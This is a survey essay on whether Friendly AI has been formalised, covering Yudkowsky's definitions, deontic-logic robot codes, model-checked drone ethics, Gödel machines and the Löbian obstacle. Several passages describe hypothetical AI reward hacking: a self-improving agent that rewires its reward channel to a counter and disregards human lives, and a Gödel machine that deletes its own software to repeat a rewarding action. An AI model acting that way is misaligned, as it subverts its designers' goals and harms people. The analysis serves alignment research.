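# Has Friendly AI Ever Been Formulated Rigorously? The Published Definitions, Theorems and Proofs

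## What Friendly AI means and what would count as a formal result

A Friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence that reliably benefits people and does not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, introduced the term in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The capital letter distinguishes the idea from ordinary friendliness, since a Friendly AI need not be pleasant company. Yudkowsky had in mind machines that rewrite their own code and may become far more intelligent than their makers, so the design has to keep working after the makers can no longer understand it.

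Critics have asked almost from the start whether the term "Friendly AI" has any exact meaning. Nobody can prove a theorem about "the good of people" until someone has defined that phrase, or part of it, mathematically. Since 2001, logicians, decision theorists and computer scientists have published a fair number of relevant definitions and theorems. Each covers only part of the idea, under stated assumptions, and some of the parts are small.

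### Two designs in prose

The founding document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. Yudkowsky adds that no solution may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution fails in the long term.

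To decide which behaviours count as Friendly, Yudkowsky first removes the disagreements that rest on facts. On an imaginary planet, two parties called Dexters and Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side causes fewer accidents and send the cars there. For the remaining disagreements, the book's section "The Actual Definition of Friendliness" divides a human mind into three layers: one that nearly all people share, one of abilities that vary along a bell curve, and one of personal beliefs and memories. It then treats each person's preference as a cloud in a space of possibilities and lays the clouds of all humanity over one another. Altruistic preferences pile up, while selfish ones spread thin because each centres on a different person. The AI's moral reasoning should converge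 on the preferences that pile up, without drawing on its programmers' personal layer.

This picture is clear enough, but it is not a formal definition. Yudkowsky doesn't specify coordinates for the space or a rule for adding the clouds, and doesn't prove that the process converges. The closest he comes to a test is requiring that the answer converge at least as far as human intuitions already do. For example, he guesses that probably 95% of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unFriendly.

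In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the institute's design recommendations rely on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for any of them. He also pointed out that only a machine that was already superintelligent could work out what the 2001 definition picks out, so its programmers would have to choose the values that guide it until then. His concern was as much political as mathematical, because a wealthy organisation could define these words to suit its own interests.

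Three years after the book, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave a new account of the goal. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. He proposes that the AI should act on the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we want to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act on those wishes only where they agree.

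Yudkowsky rightly calls this wording poetic. The essay describes the crucial step, from a complete readout of Fred's brain to Fred's volition, only as "something complicated". It names three quantities that the procedure would have to track: how unpredictable a volition is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person who supposedly has it. Yudkowsky describes all three as ad hoc. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, but the essay gives no formula for weighing them. It includes a utility function *U*(*x*), with components *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on, only to illustrate that an AI with ten commandments would ignore everything from *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅. The essay contains no theorem, and Yudkowsky notes in it that parts went out of date within two days. Other writers later tried to supply formulas for extrapolated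 volition.

The same essay does suggest a starting point for a mathematical programme. Yudkowsky writes that someone has to solve the technical problem of keeping an "abstract invariant" fixed in a self-modifying goal system before anyone argues about what an AI should want. He thought this was fairly straightforward in theory, but later work on Löb's theorem suggested that he was too optimistic.

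### What a formal result consists of

A formal definition states a property precisely enough to prove whether a given thing has it. For example, a whole number above 1 is prime if no whole numbers divide it except 1 and itself. A theorem is a statement that has been proved, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Most theorems rest on assumptions. The proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, for example, assumes that the surface is flat.

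A conjecture is an exact statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The quantum computing theorists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed one in 2009. The conjecture, as stated in Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, is that every polynomial of degree *d* that takes *n* yes-or-no inputs to a number between 0 and 1, and whose variance is constant, has some input whose influence is at least 1/poly(*d*). This is precise enough for somebody to be wrong about it, and Aaronson recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be fallacious.

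The statement became a theorem in November 2026. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) comes from the company Physical Superintelligence, whose research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model, and it includes a complete machine-checked version. In a machine-checked proof every step stands in a formal language, and a program such as Lean verifies the steps one by one. The method copes with lengths that no referee could. Later that month Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, a figure that comes from Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Humanity survived the solution of Yudkowsky's example.)

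Results about AI also have to describe choices, and most do so using concepts from decision theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, a dry walk with free hands might get 1, a walk with an umbrella 0.8, and a soaking 0. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and taking it has an expected utility of 0.8. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it could face, such as "take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%". With these utilities, that policy happens to maximise expected utility.

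### The definition of January 2005

Yudkowsky (2005) first proposed a definition in this style in a mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI*, which defines Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores highest against some target. It is recursively self-improving if it uses that ability to improve its own design, and the improved version then does the same. An invariant is a property that stays true through every change. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and only goes up by 2, being even is an invariant.

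The corresponding proof is by induction on the versions of the machine, *A*₀, *A*₁, and so on, where each version writes the next. It shows that *A*₀ has the property, and that any version with the property writes only successors that have it too. The property then holds for every version, including those that no human can understand.

Testing could not give the same assurance. If each rewrite carried an independent 1% risk of losing the goal, the chance of keeping it through a thousand rewrites would be about 0.004%. In another mailing-list comment that September, Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps do not fail independently of one another. Luke Muehlhauser later reprinted the comment in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013).

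The January post also shows why such a proof could be of little use. Suppose someone builds a physically possible, self-improving variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards, and proves that it will always keep the invariant "maximize reward channel". The programmers think of the reward channel as a big green button that they press when they are pleased. The machine could rewire the channel to an internal counter that is easy to increase, and the counter would still fit the formal definition of "reward channel". The theorem would be true, but in Yudkowsky's words "you would have proved something unhelpful". Even if the channel stayed attached to the button, the machine would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, giving no weight to human lives.

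Yudkowsky therefore splits the task into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which one can prove that a recursively self-improving optimizer stays within them.
2. Given such an invariant, design an optimizer that proves of itself that it follows it. The proof may be conditional, for example on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.
3. Devise a framework and a formal verification procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant.
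4. Intend something good.

The green-button machine passes the first two and fails the third. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would help check the translation. It would treat its programmers as a fallible part of the process that produced it, compare the invariant with what they had meant, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He wanted this comparison inside the formal theory, though with something like 90% confidence rather than the near certainty the hardware would allow. He wrote that he was still trying to figure out how to do this.

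So the 2005 post gives the form of a definition but not its content. A machine that provably maximised the number of paperclips forever would also obey an invariant. What makes an invariant *Friendly* has to come from human intentions and their translation, and the post contains no mathematics for either.

Hibbard (2005) replied that December in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, calling the provable invariant an interesting idea and fairly noting that the institute had published no details of the plan. Hibbard's argument that an AI built to suit such a proof would probably be less capable than humans is weaker. It follows the physicist Roger Penrose in relying on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But the existence of some unprovable truths does not show that the invariant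 is one of them, and a proof conditional on the consistency of arithmetic already assumes the best-known one.

### Three things "provably friendly" can mean

People used the term "Friendly AI" loosely even without the word "provably". *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects differing definitions from the institute and its circle. They include an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity, an AI designed to be low-risk, and an AI with a stable, desirable utility function. A machine that does nothing is low-risk without being beneficial, and a machine with no utility function can't meet the third definition however well it behaves. The post objects that writers shift from a broad sense to a narrow one without arguing that the narrow design is the right one to pursue.

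Literally, a provably Friendly AI is one for which somebody has proved that the world will go well once it is running. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give three reasons to doubt that such a proof is achievable. It would probably need large advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need a formal statement of Friendliness, which they thought nobody had specified precisely. If the proof depended on the physical environment, it would also need a formal description of that environment, and physics has no complete and consistent theory. They conclude that guaranteed Friendliness is out of reach and that developers should work on improving the odds.

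Yudkowsky had already rejected this reading. *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, 2010), a blog post on artificial general intelligence, reproduces a comment in which Yudkowsky explains that the proof was meant to cover only what happens inside the processor, an environment deterministic enough for proofs, and not physical outcomes. One would try to prove that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it will "provably preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies".

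That sentence contains two claims. The first is that the machine currently picks the actions it believes best serve the goal. The second is that before the machine replaces itself, it must prove that the replacement reasons the same way and will require the same proof of its own replacement. A chess program that always plays the move its own evaluation ranks highest has a property like the first, but not the second, since it writes no successors.

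Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, pointed out that an AI can be internally Friendly, meaning that its reasoning has the property, without being physically Friendly, meaning that people end up better off. In his deliberately extreme example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000, so building a machine that intelligent would get everyone killed even if its internal proof were flawless. Goertzel allows that one can rule out such cases by assumption, but the assumptions must then be stated, and they are only as good as the science behind them. Using the science of the 1800s, a physicist could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible.

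Yudkowsky's formula contains the words "given its beliefs", so a machine that wants its patients to recover but mistakes a poison for a medicine satisfies the theorem even as it administers the poison. The internal proof still has value, but someone must also establish the link between the machine's reasoning and the world. Goertzel thought that link was harder to formalise than the internal property.

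Goertzel also worked on the internal half. In posts from the same month, which *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) continues, he separates the choice of a beneficial goal from what he calls steadfastness, the ability to keep a goal under self-modification. He sketches a machine in which an outside component scores possible futures against the goal and certain basic parts never change. He suggests that such a machine will very likely keep its architecture if the scoring component works and nobody tampers with the hardware. He calls this a "vague conjecture", and nine days later he reported some proofs in a margin and theorems that were "pretty weak". The posts do not state the claim precisely enough for anyone to refute it, so it was not yet a conjecture in the strict sense.

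### What a proof leaves uncovered

Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI in 2013, looked to cryptography to judge how much confidence a good theorem about the inside of a machine would justify. Cryptographers have decades of experience with the phrase "provably secure".

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof that breaking it was as hard as factoring a very large number. Muehlhauser counts three ways in which such a proof falls short of security. First, the difficulty of factoring is itself an assumption. Second, the formal requirements may leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break Rabin's scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Other attackers have exploited error messages or a computer's power use, which security proofs do not usually mention. Third, the proof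 is sometimes wrong. A digital signature scheme published in 2007 came with a four-page security proof that contained an undetected error, and two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break.

Friendliness has the same problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, feared that a design would be accepted as safe and that either the proof or the formal notion of "safety" would then turn out to be wrong. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* shows Karnofsky, a critic of the institute, quoting Dai's comment to illustrate his own doubts.

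Machine checking has since removed much of the risk of faulty proofs, but it does not catch a faulty specification, the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy case of the same mistake as the green button, with lower stakes. In a hypothetical Lean library, "IsPrime" means a prime number greater than 3. Lean will correctly verify that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 on division by 6, but a reader who assumes that "IsPrime" has its usual meaning will wrongly conclude that this is true of all primes, including 2 and 3.

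*Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes the checker, perhaps with a full proof, but differs from what its author meant. It cites numerous examples from attempts to formalise the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, including missing assumptions and muddled variables. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, also had to revise its specifications repeatedly to match the behaviour it intended, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Muehlhauser expects friendliness to be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, at which humans have a poor record.

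Muehlhauser holds that a Friendly AI with a proof might work and one without a proof certainly won't. The first claim follows from the argument about cryptography, but the second does not. It assumes that no weaker kind of evidence will be enough for a machine that rewrites itself.

Readers can judge a published result on Friendly AI by asking four questions. What does the author define in mathematical terms? What does the author prove about it, rather than conjecture or hope? What does the proof assume about the machine, the people and the world? Which of Yudkowsky's four problems does the result address: finding provable invariants, building a machine that keeps one, translating human intentions, or intending something good? No theorem can settle the last problem, though a theorem can make clear how much it leaves to the people who write the goal.

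## Proving that a robot obeys a moral code written in logic

In autumn 2005, the year of Yudkowsky's mailing-list definition, the logicians Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed proving that a robot's actions conform to a moral code chosen by people. They presented the idea at a symposium of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. In a later journal article, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) argue that robots should perform only those actions that they can prove permissible under a code selected by humans and written in a formal logic. They want proofs of two conditions: that robots take only permissible actions, and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, ties and conflicts aside. These robots do not rewrite themselves, so the question of an invariant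 does not arise.

### A logic of "ought"

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard version, ○*P* means that it ought to be the case that *P*. The other two notions follow from this one. *P* is forbidden if ○¬*P* (¬ means "not"), and permitted if ¬○¬*P*. Two axioms do most of the work:

- ○(*P* → *Q*) → (○*P* → ○*Q*). If it ought to be that *P* implies *Q*, and *P* ought to be, then *Q* ought to be.
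- ○*P* → ¬○¬*P*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

A further rule makes everything provable obligatory, which sounds odd but only means that no duty can require breaking the laws of logic.

The formal "ought" differs slightly from the English one. In the logic, "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail or burn the letter", because mailing it implies mailing or burning it. Logicians call this Ross's paradox and usually attribute it to the English word "or", according to *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges*. The paradox is fairly harmless, since a robot that burns the letter still breaks the original duty to mail it.

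A bigger drawback for robotics is that standard deontic logic does not represent agents. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "agent *α* sees to it that *P*" and another for "*α* ought to see to it that *P*".

### Two robots in a hospital

The worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

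People rate the four possible outcomes in advance. The best (+!!) is that the life support stays on and the drug arrives on time. The outcome is bad (−) if only the drug is late, very bad (−!) if only the life support is off, and worst (−!!) if both happen. The four candidate codes are J, a harsh utilitarian code for R1; J\*, which extends J to R2; O, a common-sense code for R2; and O\*, which extends O to R1.

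| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Outcome if both robots obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | switch off life support | (no rule) | −! or −!! |
| J\* | switch off life support | delay the drug | −!! |
| O | (no rule) | give the drug on time | −! or +!! |
| O\* | keep life support on | give the drug on time | +!! |

The authors use a theorem prover to check whether (+!!) follows from each code. It follows from O\* but not from the other three. O fails because it does not forbid R1 from killing its patient.

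The proof is correct, but people supplied nearly everything in it, including the ratings, the codes and the assumption that the robots obey. Under one axiom, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *P*, then it does bring *P* about. The authors call such doubled obligations "stringent" and describe the assumption as natural and key. So the theorem compares codes on the assumption that the robots follow them, and someone still has to show that a given robot does.

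Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, repeated the exercise independently with standard deontic logic and a general-purpose prover called Hyper. Hyper took about 2.6 seconds to prove that if O\* holds, no outcome other than (+!!) is permitted. Their version needs no axiom of obedience, but it reaches the weaker conclusion that under O\* the best outcome *ought* to come about.

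### When somebody breaks a rule

Bringsjord and colleagues name three problems with their method. The most interesting is that people, at least, sometimes fail in their duties. They illustrate it with a 1963 puzzle by Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery. It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient he is going to. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones doesn't operate. By the first axiom above, the first two statements about Jones imply that he ought to tell the patient, while the last two imply that he ought not to. The second axiom rules this out, so an ordinary lapse produces a contradiction.

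A contradiction is dangerous in a machine that acts on proofs, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) demonstrate this with European data protection law in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. In their example, a company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Its agreement with its customer also requires it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. The company then processes the data of a man called Peter unlawfully. They encoded these rules and facts in standard deontic logic and gave them to Isabelle/HOL, a program that finds and checks proofs. It derived a contradiction within milliseconds. When asked, it also proved that there is a duty to kill Mary, who does not appear in the example.

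The remedy is a conditional obligation, ○(*Q*/*P*), read as "*Q* is obligatory, given *P*". In Lennart Åqvist's system E, the version used here, a model consists of possible worlds and a relation that says which are at least as good as which. ○(*Q*/*P*) is true if *Q* holds in all the best of the worlds where *P* holds. In the best worlds where the company has processed the data lawfully, it keeps the data, and in the best worlds where it has processed the data unlawfully, it erases them. These are different worlds, so the two duties no longer conflict. When the rules were rewritten in this form, Isabelle/HOL found a model in which they all hold together, and a counterexample to the claim that they imply a duty to kill Mary.

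This example belongs to LogiKEy, a framework in which a designer can swap the logic, the moral or legal theory, or the application while keeping the same proof software. Isabelle/HOL works in a more general logic, so each deontic logic has to be translated into that logic. The translation of system E has been proved faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in the general logic.

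Bringsjord and colleagues also raised the problem of speed. They expected a realistic hospital to need at most about four million formulas and thought provers could already handle that many. A prover should also be guaranteed to stop with an answer. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives an algorithm with this guarantee for logics of the kind Horty devised, and describes it as the first to work directly on the formulas by searching for proofs.

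### The doctrine of double effect

The hospital codes are bare lists of duties. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalise a subtler principle, which moral philosophers have long used for actions with both good and bad effects. In their version an action complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than some positive amount *γ*.
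3. The agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

They turn the first four into formulas and leave the fifth for later, since it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". To test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, they delete every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect from the description of the situation. If the good effect no longer comes about, the bad effect was a means to it. They try this on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can divert it to a side track where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third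 person in front of it. With the third person deleted, the two still survive in the first case, so the third person's death is a side effect, but in the second case nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means.

Each death counts as −1 and *γ* is 0.5, so killing one to save two passes the second condition in both stories. The group's theorem prover confirmed that both actions also pass the first and third conditions, and that only pushing fails the fourth. The checks took just over a second in all. The group admits that its definition of "means" is imperfect and becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object, as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks.

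Two features of the formalisation limit what passing its test establishes. The 2006 article required a proof that an action is permissible. The first condition here requires only that the agent's knowledge contain no proof that the action is forbidden, and the ban on intending harm has the same form. An action therefore passes if the code's writers forgot to prohibit it. A program also cannot always confirm that no proof exists, because provability in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no single program can correctly determine for every input whether a proof exists.

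The other limitation is that a verifier has to know what the machine intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that this makes a complete black box impossible to verify. They imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine, although the two behave identically. Asking the machine what it intends would mean relying on its honesty. In the trolley runs, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoided this problem by writing the duty to save the two people into the axioms and deriving the intention from it.

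### Checking every run of a program

None of this shows that an actual robot obeys its code. A team around Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, used model checking so that obedience could be proved instead of assumed. A model checker tests a formula against every possible execution of a system. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that their version checks the executions of the program itself, not of a simplified model of it.

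The program, Ethan, makes the high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft. It consists of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The team assumes that Ethan's normal plans are ethical because they have been verified against the rules that human pilots follow. If those plans run out, Ethan gets new ones from a separate planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. Ethan ranks these plans by the most serious concern each might violate, and breaks ties by counting violations.

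*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an early account of the system by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives the example of an aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The concerns, from least to most serious, are damaging itself, hitting airport hardware, hitting a person and hitting a manned aircraft. Turning left risks damaging itself and hitting airport hardware, turning right risks damaging itself and hitting a person, and carrying straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The aircraft turns left, into the runway lights.

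In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report verifying that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If it does something unethical, every other available plan was worse. This is a theorem about a running program, and it has much the same form as the internal half of Yudkowsky's formula, including the clause about beliefs.

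The early account's program listing for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in the opposite order, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, that policy would send the aircraft straight on into the manned one. The listing is presumably a misprint, since the authors report that the agent turned left. But a model checker would have certified that the agent obeyed either list, so a proof of obedience does not show that the list is right.

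### Where the code and the facts come from

These proofs are useful only if people get the code right. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, see room for error both in programming the rules and in stating rules that reflect our values. Even a fairly simple care robot that they survey, with six possible actions, needed a principle that divides its options into 13 regions. Bringsjord and colleagues say that if a robot's code gives no verdict, the robot should stop and wait while human overseers work one out. They also say that if nobody can write down governing principles in clear English, engineers should not deploy robots in life-or-death situations at all. That policy is sensible, but in proposing it they concede that the method can't help where people can't state what they want.

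One could also try to derive the code instead of choosing it. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a machine-checked version of an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which concludes that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. Others have proposed this principle as a limit on artificial general intelligence. The software found and helped to repair minor gaps in Gewirth's reasoning, and the conclusion now follows rigorously from the premises. But the premises are still open to dispute, and the proof treats "freedom and well-being" as a single undefined symbol, so it gives a robot no way to determine whether a particular patient is well.

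All these codes have the same gap between their formulas and the world. Bringsjord and colleagues write part of Asimov's First Law as a formula: if *x* is a robot, *y* is a human and *p* is injurious to *y*, then *x* ought to see to it that *p* does not happen. The logic includes no method for recognising a human or an injury. Dennis and Fisher found that the published case studies either used very simple methods to turn sensor data into such statements or had an "oracle" supply them. An early system for military robots assumed accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war".

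Dennis and Fisher would give each ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, its own module for interpreting the evidence, so that engineers can verify the moral reasoning separately from the perception. The perception modules would still have to be verified by some other means. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) ask how another agent should adjudicate between contradictory reports from several sensing robots. They regard such contradictions as virtually guaranteed. Adjudicating between reports doesn't help when all the robots make the same mistake.

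The proofs also require a machine that decides by explicit reasoning. One of the robots that Dennis and Fisher survey scored its options with a weighted sum. To verify it, the team first had to convert the scores into logical comparisons of who would be harmed and how badly. Later work still starts from models built for verification. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), for example, specifies its ethical decision models as Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, so that it can check them. A trained neural network has no such structure, so proofs about one need other methods.

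LogiKEy puts the logic in a separate layer. Any kind of planner may propose an action, and an ethical reasoner checks it before the machine carries it out. The planner can be opaque, as long as the reasoner receives an accurate description of what the action will do. The layer also has to stay in place. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that ethical control will be "dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into the operating system. This would protect the layer from faulty software running above it, but not from a machine that can rewrite its own operating system.

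## Proving that a self-modifying AI keeps its goal

An ethical layer in the operating system can't restrain a machine that rewrites its operating system. Yudkowsky's 2005 definition required an invariant that survives every rewrite. One way to get it is to make the machine prove, before each change to its code, that the change serves its goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described such a machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

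### The Gödel machine

The machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, runs two programs in parallel. One deals with the outside world using any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, whatever the designers know about the environment, the utility function, and the machine's entire initial code, including the proof searcher itself. In the standard version, utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

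The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

Here *u* is expected utility from time *t* onwards. Once the searcher has such a proof, the machine transfers control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. The proof doesn't have to calculate the value of either side. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8:00 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

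Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such switch is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a better replacement. The proof takes a few lines. Not switching means continuing the search, so a proof that switching has higher expected utility than not switching already accounts for anything the search would find later.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent but, strictly speaking, they must also be true. A consistent set of axioms can still describe the hardware or the world wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Optimality is also relative to what can be proved from the axioms, so the machine must pass over any improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions the machine will never prove a target theorem.

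The machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. A 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter supports this rule. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result as showing that self-modification is harmless for an agent that judges possible futures by its current utility function. A "hedonistic" agent is dangerous because it judges each future by the utility function it would have by then, so it gains by adopting one that is easy to satisfy.

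A self-modifying AI can keep its utility function even if that function is a bad one. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11, which is the same problem as Yudkowsky's green button. Schmidhuber also mentions environments where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever. In such an environment, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

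### Goertzel's fixed parts

Unlike the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any of its own code, Goertzel's 2010 architecture with an outside evaluator forbids some rewrites, which ought to make a proof easier. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* describes a version in which a predictor estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each possible future, and a searcher looks for better programs. A hard-wired tester checks predictors against the historical record. A fixed metaprogram installs whichever operating program has the highest expected score. It can also replace the searcher and the predictor, but not the evaluator, the tester or itself, and the system's goal includes preserving this arrangement.

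Goertzel called the result he hoped for the "Chinese Parent Theorem", after a friend's remark that such a machine needs a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals. He suspected that preserving a formally defined goal was the easier part. If the evaluator is itself a self-improving AI, it needs its own evaluator, and the series has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or fixed code. The evaluator must also update the goal as the world changes while preserving its "spirit", which Goertzel considered very subjective. To turn the idea into a conjecture, someone would have to define the class of environments and specify how reliably the goal must survive in them.

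### An agent that acts only on proofs

Schmidhuber's theorem applies once the machine has found a proof. It doesn't show that the machine can find one when its replacement will also act on proofs that nobody has seen yet. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that are very similar to itself and share its goal, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

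Suppose a railway signalling computer has the goal *G* that no two trains are ever on the same section of track. It reasons in a theory *T*, a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and a description of the railway. It performs an action *b*, such as turning a signal green, only if *T* proves "if I do *b*, then *G*". This condition is written □(*b* → *G*), where □*φ* means "*T* proves *φ*". If the computer finds no proof, it leaves the signals red, which is safe.

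Now suppose the computer could install a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but a faster processor. Installing it is an action, so the computer needs a proof that this action preserves *G*. It can't go through the successor's future moves one by one, because it does not know them. If it did, it would hardly need the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, restate as a requirement: trust in a successor has to come from abstract reasoning about its properties. The computer therefore has to reason about all possible moves at once:

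1. The successor does *b* only if *T* proves that *b* preserves *G*.
2. If *T* proves that *b* preserves *G*, then *b* does preserve *G*.
3. So whatever the successor does preserves *G*.

The computer can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. The problem is line 2, a statement about the reliability of *T* that the computer has to prove in *T* itself.

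### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for every sentence *φ*, if *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* proves *φ*.

So *T* can prove □*φ* → *φ* only if it already proves *φ*. The argument uses three facts about □. If *T* proves *φ*, then *T* also proves □*φ*. *T* proves that □(*φ* → *χ*) and □*φ* together imply □*χ*. *T* also proves □*φ* → □□*φ*. Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence *ψ* that *T* proves equivalent to □*ψ* → *φ*. Suppose that *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*.

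1. *T* proves *ψ* → (□*ψ* → *φ*), and therefore □*ψ* → (□□*ψ* → □*φ*).
2. *T* also proves □*ψ* → □□*ψ*, so it proves □*ψ* → □*φ*.
3. Combining this with the supposition, *T* proves □*ψ* → *φ*.
4. That sentence is equivalent to *ψ*, so *T* proves *ψ*, and therefore □*ψ*.
5. From lines 3 and 4, *T* proves *φ*.

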